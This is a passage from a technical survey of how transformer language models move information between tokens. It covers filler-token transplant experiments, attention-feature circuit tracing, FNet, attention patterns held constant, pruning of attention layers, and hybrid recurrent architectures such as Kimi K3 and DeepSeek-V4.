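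A readable number could still be a by-product, so they tested whether the model used it. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as one asking for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and another asking for Beethoven's plus 93 (149). They then replaced the keys and values stored at the dots in one prompt with those from the other. Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the other prompt's answer rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking to 11th, and in 13 per cent of cases it became the model's answer.

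For sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 per cent of the shift in rank that came from transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions produced little shift. This shows that not every disturbance of the filler has the same effect.

The model may also use other routes, since most of the transplants didn't swap the answer. On the systems of equations, they changed the model's answer in about 35 per cent of cases but produced the other prompt's answer in only 6 per cent, so they disrupted the calculation more often than they redirected it. The tasks' intermediate results were also single words or numbers, which are unusually easy to find.

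Not every gain from filler comes from such a relay. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before it, on multiplication problems without solved examples. Accuracy was 57.3 per cent with no filler, 60.9 with ordinary filler and 60.7 with blocked filler. The blocked filler received no information from the question, so it couldn't have helped compute the answer, and this small gain needs another explanation.

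Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, offer one. They placed long rows of symbols such as slashes before the question and found slightly higher scores in all six models they tested. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3 to 74.6 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. In their account, the extra tokens take some of the attention and offer nearly identical value vectors. A head's old output $o$ then becomes roughly

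$$o' = \lambda o + b$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention left for the original tokens and $b$ is nearly the same for every question. This is the dilution that breaks superposition, here with a useful side effect. Shi and colleagues argue that it leaves fewer values close to zero inside the first feed-forward network. They got similar gains by shifting those values directly, with no extra tokens at all.

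*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding spaces, full stops and similar tokens raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12 percentage points, with much smaller gains in larger models. Dilution may also contribute to results like these, so a higher score after adding filler is not enough to show that one position has done computation that another uses. Showing that requires a transplant or a similar experiment. Such experiments gave positive results for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on the tasks used by Brauer and colleagues.

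### Tracing features with attention held fixed

The experiments so far have mostly changed whole vectors, which can hold many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a short list of features. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as "plural noun".

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used such features to make a much narrower cut. After "the men in the park", Pythia-70M, a very small decoder, normally predicts a plural verb such as "are". Removing the plural features at "men" made it predict a singular verb instead. The verb comes after "park", so attention must carry the plural information forward from "men". Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the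 singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, from 2025, tries to map all the important links between features for a given prompt. It produces an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature at some position and each link gives the effect of one feature on another. To build the graph, the researchers replaced the feed-forward networks with transcoders, which do the same job using features, and held the attention patterns fixed from the original run. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why attention was frozen and try to add what this leaves out.

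Holding the attention patterns fixed applies the free-body method. The attention weights are taken as given, like a known tension in the string between two blocks, so each head becomes a fixed linear map from the other positions to the current one.

Suppose a feature with direction $v_s$ and strength $f_s$ is active at position $j$, and one with direction $v_t$ and strength $f_t$ is active at position $i$ in the next layer. The part of the link between them that runs through attention is

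$$\sum_h f_s f_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h v_s\right) a^h_{ij}$$

Fixing the weights $a^h_{ij}$ restores superposition for that prompt, meaning that the contributions of different source features add up. Otherwise, there would be no clear way to divide an effect among its causes.

The drawback is that the graph can't explain the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly shows a strong link from "Sally" in the first sentence to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word. They write that for many prompts, this missing information makes the graphs useless.

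Nor can a graph with fixed patterns predict reliably what would happen if the prompt changed, since the attention weights could change too.

### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues recover part of this by going back to the scores. A head's queries and keys are both linear in the vectors they come from. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

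$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{u,w} f_u f_w \, v_u^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K v_w + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $u$ indexes the features at the reading position, and $w$ indexes those at the position it reads from. The remaining terms contain constants and whatever the features don't capture. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations contributed most to the head's attention.

Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which heads carry each link. The number of routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. Each term in the sum over $h$ then gives the contribution of one head. However, the links through feed-forward networks are no longer linear, which makes them more specific to the prompt and may make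 them harder to interpret.

In the Aunt Sally example, the method found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to a title before a first name and copy information from "Aunt" to that position, which activates a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to that feature in particular. When the researchers removed the feature from the keys of the heads involved, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".

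They had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this result. Their explanation is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer often starts attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes. If other models compensate in the same way, experiments that cut attention in a few places will tend to underestimate how much the model normally relies on it.

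An even clearer case is the yes-or-no question of whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. With "yellow" in the question, a feature for plausible properties led to "Yes", and with "red", a feature for discordant statements led to "No". Both features got strong input from features at "banana", but differences in that input didn't explain the different answers.

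One group of attention heads carried the link for "yellow" and another carried the link for "red". Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the first group's attention scores and lowered the second's, while pairing "banana" with "red" did the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". In this case the comparison takes place in the attention scores, which the original method treats as given.

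The repair is incomplete because it explains the scores but not how they compete in the softmax, which can also determine where a head attends. The method lists the negative terms at other positions, but someone has to look through them by hand. Multitoken transcoders, which the Transformer Circuits Thread described in 2025, build attention into the features. But they combine attention patterns taken from the original model, so they don't explain where those patterns come from either.

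The features also miss some of the content. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the researchers showed that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't work out how the model computes that feature, because most of the input from other tokens was left unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features directly in the queries and keys, and calculates how much of each attention score those features leave unexplained.

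A label that fits a head on one prompt may not fit it on others. The Transformer Circuits Thread post on HeadVis, a 2026 tool for inspecting attention heads, warns that a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on the examples chosen to study it. Kamath and colleagues likewise label heads only by their role in the prompt being studied.

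## Models built with less or fixed mixing

Researchers can also test how much mixing a Transformer needs by building one with less of it, or by removing some from a trained model, and seeing what the model can still do. Such experiments can show whether tokens have to exchange information at all, whether the pattern of exchange has to depend on the text, and whether every layer needs access to every earlier token. The answers can differ, since a model can do well without text-dependent patterns and still fail completely without mixing.

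### A Fourier transform in place of attention

Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, replaced every attention step in a BERT-style encoder with a discrete Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing that has no learned numbers. Number the positions and the entries of each vector from 0, and let $x_{j,l}$ be entry $l$ of the vector at position $j$. With $n$ tokens and $d$ entries per vector, entry $m$ of the step's output at position $i$ is

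$$\sum_{j}\sum_{l} x_{j,l}\,\cos\!\left(2\pi\left(\frac{ij}{n} + \frac{lm}{d}\right)\right)$$

The cosines act as attention weights, but they depend only on the tokens' positions, not their content. This step has no softmax, so superposition holds within it for texts of a given length. Every position in FNet receives input from every other position in every layer, so FNet doesn't mix less than BERT.

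Lee-Thorp and colleagues trained FNet and several variants from scratch, then tested them on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. In the table, MNLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. QNLI involves deciding whether a passage answers a question, STS-B involves rating how similar two sentences are, and SST-2 involves deciding whether a film review is positive.

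| Mixing step | GLUE average | MNLI | QNLI | STS-B | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (BERT-base) | 83.3 | 84 | 91 | 89 | 93 |
| Learned weights, the same for every text | 77.0 | 74 | 80 | 67 | 94 |
| Fourier transform (FNet) | 76.7 | 72 | 80 | 79 | 95 |
| Fourier transform, with attention in the last two layers | 80.6 | 78 | 88 | 86 | 94 |
| Fixed random weights | 56.6 | 51 | 61 | 4 | 76 |
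| No mixing | 49.3 | 34 | 52 | failed | 48 |

Without mixing, the model performed at chance on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2. This is partly due to the test setup. A BERT classifier normally takes its answer from the first position, which holds the same special marker in every text, so without mixing that position contains no information about the text.

FNet kept 92 per cent of BERT's average score. It lost 10 to 12 points on MNLI, QNLI and STS-B, which all compare two pieces of text, and nothing on film reviews. A possible reason is that the first position receives a plain sum over all the tokens in the first layer, because the term $ij/n$ in the formula is zero at position 0. A sum may be enough to tell whether a review contains mostly positive words, but checking a passage against a question requires matching particular words between the two. Two attention steps at the end of the network recovered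 most of the loss on QNLI and STS-B.

In larger models, the gap between BERT and FNet shrank to about 3 points, which Lee-Thorp and colleagues attributed to less stable training in the large BERT. They tested only encoders and left text-generating decoders for future work.

### Constant patterns in trained encoders

FNet had its whole training to adapt to fixed mixing. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took models that had learned with ordinary attention and made their patterns constant. For each head $h$, they averaged the attention pattern $A^h$ over a collection $D$ of texts and used the average for every input:

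$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e \in D} A^h_e$$

The head copies from the same positions for every text, but the content it copies varies because the value vectors still depend on the text. Hassid and colleagues tested three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. They kept the models' weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the vectors the models produced.

The table gives scores for RoBERTa-base, including a version in which each position attends only to itself. The grammar task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, and a score of 0 is no better than chance.

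| Task | Original patterns | Constant patterns | Each position reads only itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Constant attention patterns lowered scores by an average of 8 per cent across all models and tasks, though RoBERTa's grammar score fell by a third. When only the half of the heads that depended least on the text used constant patterns, scores barely changed. In about 90 per cent of the averaged patterns, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, which doesn't require information about what the words are.

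On film reviews, the version without mixing scored 0.80 in Hassid and colleagues' tests but only 48 per cent in FNet's, probably because Hassid and colleagues' classifier combined the vectors from all positions, which is itself a form of mixing. For names and parts of speech, the classifier used one position at a time, so it added no mixing. Most words have a usual part of speech, which explains how a model can score 0.87 on that task from single words. But a name such as "Washington" can refer to a person or a place, and the score for names fell to 0.55. Constant attention patterns brought it back to 0.89, so the model needed information from the surrounding words, but the mixing hardly needed to adapt to each sentence.

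None of these inputs was longer than 256 tokens. A constant pattern can always copy the previous word, but it can't find the last mention of a name when its position varies. The constant patterns also hurt performance more when the models had to predict hidden words, the task closest to what a language model does. On that task, the logarithm of the perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, rose by 1 to 1.5.

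Hassid and colleagues suspect that this is because the models had specialised in that task. They point to ELECTRA, an encoder trained differently, which lost only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at the task to begin with, so its score may have had less room to fall. Models that scored higher with their original patterns also lost more, which suggests that text-dependent attention is part of the reason they perform better.

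### Removing attention steps from language models

In a decoder, removing an attention step leaves the residual stream to pass that point unchanged. The other layers keep their weights, and most studies do no further training. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, chose the steps to remove by how little they changed the vector. If $x$ is the vector before the step and $y$ the vector after attention has added to it, the step's importance is

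$$1 - \cos(x, y)$$

A step that turns the vector by 10 degrees scores only about 0.015. The method therefore removes the steps with the smallest shifts first.

Removing 8 of Mistral 7B's 32 attention steps lowered its average score on eight tests from 70.3 to 69.8, while removing 8 feed-forward steps lowered it to 53.4. The comparison isn't quite even, because a feed-forward step usually holds more learned numbers than an attention step (about twice as many in GPT-2), but the gap is large.

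Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, could work without a limited number of its attention steps. MMLU, one of the four tests in the average below, has four-option exam questions, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Attention steps removed | Average of four tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| 12 | 65.8 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 38.2 |
| 20 | 38.6 | 23.0 |

With 12 attention steps left, the model did no better than chance on MMLU. The larger Llama 3 70B, which has 80 attention steps, lost no points when 32 were removed and less than 2 points when 40 were removed.

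Later work confirms that models can do without a moderate number of attention steps. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95 per cent of its performance after losing 12 attention steps. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 from each of five models and often found little loss of accuracy. They also cite an experiment on Mistral in which removing 12 attention steps left MMLU accuracy above 60 per cent, while removing 4 feed-forward steps reduced it to below 30 per cent.

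Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage, though. Tropeano and colleagues found that the models' confidence often became a worse guide to whether they were right, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same. Some of the tests are also poor measures of damage. On one set of film reviews with two possible answers, Llama 2 7B scored 49 per cent before any removal, which is about what guessing would give, so its score could hardly get worse. On another set, removing a single attention step raised its accuracy from 62 to 78 per cent.

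Whether feed-forward or attention steps matter more can depend on the test. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, removed the last third of the attention steps from Llama 2 13B, and its average over four tests fell from 58.5 to 56.8. Removing the last third of the feed-forward steps lowered it to 48.2. On MMLU alone, removing the attention steps hurt more, leaving a score of 51.3, compared with 53.4 without the feed-forward steps. But when they kept the final layer and removed earlier feed-forward steps, the MMLU score dropped to 20.4, so this test is very sensitive to which steps are removed.

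*Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports a stronger exception. It studied a version of Mistral that turns each text into a single vector, so that a search program can compare texts by their vectors. Removing 16 attention steps brought the search scores close to zero on several datasets, while removing 16 feed-forward steps left moderate scores on many. This model has to gather a whole text into one vector, whereas answering a short multiple-choice question requires much less gathering. That may be why removing attention seems to do so little harm to language models in the usual tests.

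### Why so much attention looks redundant

*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names three causes of redundancy in attention: heads concentrate on a few tokens, the tokens' vectors are already similar to each other, and the vector that attention adds is short compared with the existing one. The redundancy also appears in models with random weights, so at least part of it comes from the architecture rather than from training.

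*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measures redundancy differently. It trains a linear map to predict what attention will add at a position, using only that position's own vector from before the step. If $a$ is the true output and $\hat a$ the prediction, the redundancy is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\lVert a - \hat a \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

The average $R$ was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.92 in GPT-2 Medium, and 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers. An $R$ of 0.84 means that the error's length is 16 per cent of the output's.

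The position's own vector nearly determines what attention will add, but this supports the single-token view less strongly than it seems to. By the middle layers, that vector already contains what earlier attention steps brought in, and attention sinks make part of the output easy to predict. New information about the text would be in the unpredictable remainder, which can matter even if it is small.

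The removal experiments have the same limit. Mistral without 8 attention steps still has 24, which leaves plenty of opportunity for information to move between tokens, and in theory two steps can be enough for a lookup. The experiments show that trained models have more attention steps than common short tests require. They don't show that tokens could be processed independently, and the models with no mixing are evidence that they couldn't. The steps that can be removed tend to be late ones, which fits Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that some tasks need information from other tokens mainly in the earlier layers.

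### Current models that seldom read everything

Many current models no longer let every layer read the whole text. The main reason is the cost of the KV cache.

The simplest way to reduce mixing is a local window, in which each position attends only to the most recent tokens. Earlier text can still influence it indirectly through successive layers. With a window of 2,048 tokens, ten such layers could pass information across about 20,000 tokens.

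*DeepSeek-V4* combines a short window with two kinds of compressed reading. In one, the model merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, and a small scoring network, the indexer, picks a fixed number of entries for each new token to read. In the other, the model merges many more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 21 layers that pick 512 entries and 20 that read all of a cache compressed 128 to 1. In a text of a million tokens, each of those 20 layers would read about 7,800 entries. The DeepSeek developers report that the cache for a text of that length is about 2 per cent of the size that a common design with 8 sets of keys and values would need.

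A token that attends to 512 entries still depends on the others, because the indexer scores them too and a change elsewhere in the text can alter which 512 it selects. An added token can also push an old entry out of the selection completely, whereas softmax alone would only reduce its weight.

Other models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a running summary of fixed size. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 and its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro. Figures for Qwen3.8 27B come from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, and those for the smaller Granite-4.0-H 1B and RecurrentGemma 2B come from *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives its own layer counts.

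| Model | Layers with full attention | What the other layers do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | 69 are recurrent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | none | 69 are recurrent, 24 read up to 2,048 selected tokens |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 of 64 | 48 are recurrent |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B | 1 in 10 | the rest are recurrent |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | none | 2 in 3 are recurrent, 1 in 3 reads a window of 2,048 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | 2 of 40 read a local window, 38 read selected compressed entries |

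In Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis reports, the full-attention layers are spread evenly, with one at every fourth layer and one more at the very end.

These savings do not have to harm retrieval from long texts. *Kimi Linear*, the smaller predecessor of K3, scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of tests in which a model must find and combine details hidden in a long input. That was the best result in a comparison that gave every design the same amount of training. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its largest model, at its highest reasoning setting, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with inputs of up to a million tokens.

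More full attention can make retrieval worse. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) tested different ratios of full-attention layers to layers that read summaries of distant text. Using equal numbers of the two improved mathematics performance but lowered the average RULER score to 78.72. However, the full-attention layers appeared to connect distant parts of the text when the model had to find a detail outside its local window. The developers suspect that this is why the combined model retrieved such details more reliably than a model with summaries alone.

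*Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that linear recurrent layers are good at recalling knowledge and at tasks that span very few tokens, while recall from more than a few hundred tokens back needs attention. It predicts that hybrids will keep needing some attention until recall inside the recurrent layers improves. So the model needs some precise way to access distant text, but not every layer has to reach every earlier token.

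### Mixing without attention

A recurrent layer also moves information between tokens. Kimi K3 and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) use a type called Kimi Delta Attention, which despite its name has no softmax and no separate store for each token. It keeps a table of numbers $S$ and updates it at every token $t$:

$$\bar S = D_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar S + \beta_t\, k_t\left(v_t - \bar S^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

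$D_t$ makes old content fade at a separate rate for each row of the table. The term $\bar S^{\top} k_t$ is the value that the table currently returns for the key $k_t$. The layer subtracts it from the new value $v_t$ and writes the difference with strength $\beta_t$. If the table returns 3 for a key and a new token with the same key has the value 5, the layer adds 2, scaled by $\beta_t$. The output at position $t$ is $S_t^{\top} q_t$, where $q_t$ is the query.

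The table stays the same size however long the text is, which makes distant text hard to recall. With keys of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to each other. If the table stores more keys than that, writing under one key disturbs what the table returns for others.

Some models also use short convolutions, which add a weighted sum of the last few positions' vectors to the current one. Raschka lists them among the features of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters from Thinking Machines Lab.

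In all these models, tokens can affect each other without attention, if attention means the softmax step. Deleting all 24 full-attention layers of Kimi K3 would leave 69 layers that still mix tokens. In a hybrid, earlier tokens appear in the attention line of the two-line layer and also in a second kind of line, where they are combined in $S$.

These other layers also take part in retrieval, which full attention was expected to handle. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models the linear-attention layers build the query that the softmax layers then use to search the text. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), adding random noise to the window or recurrent layers hurt performance on long texts more than adding the same noise to full-attention layers without position encoding. Attention patterns from the full-attention layers would therefore show which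 parts of a long text a hybrid attends to, but not how it selected them.
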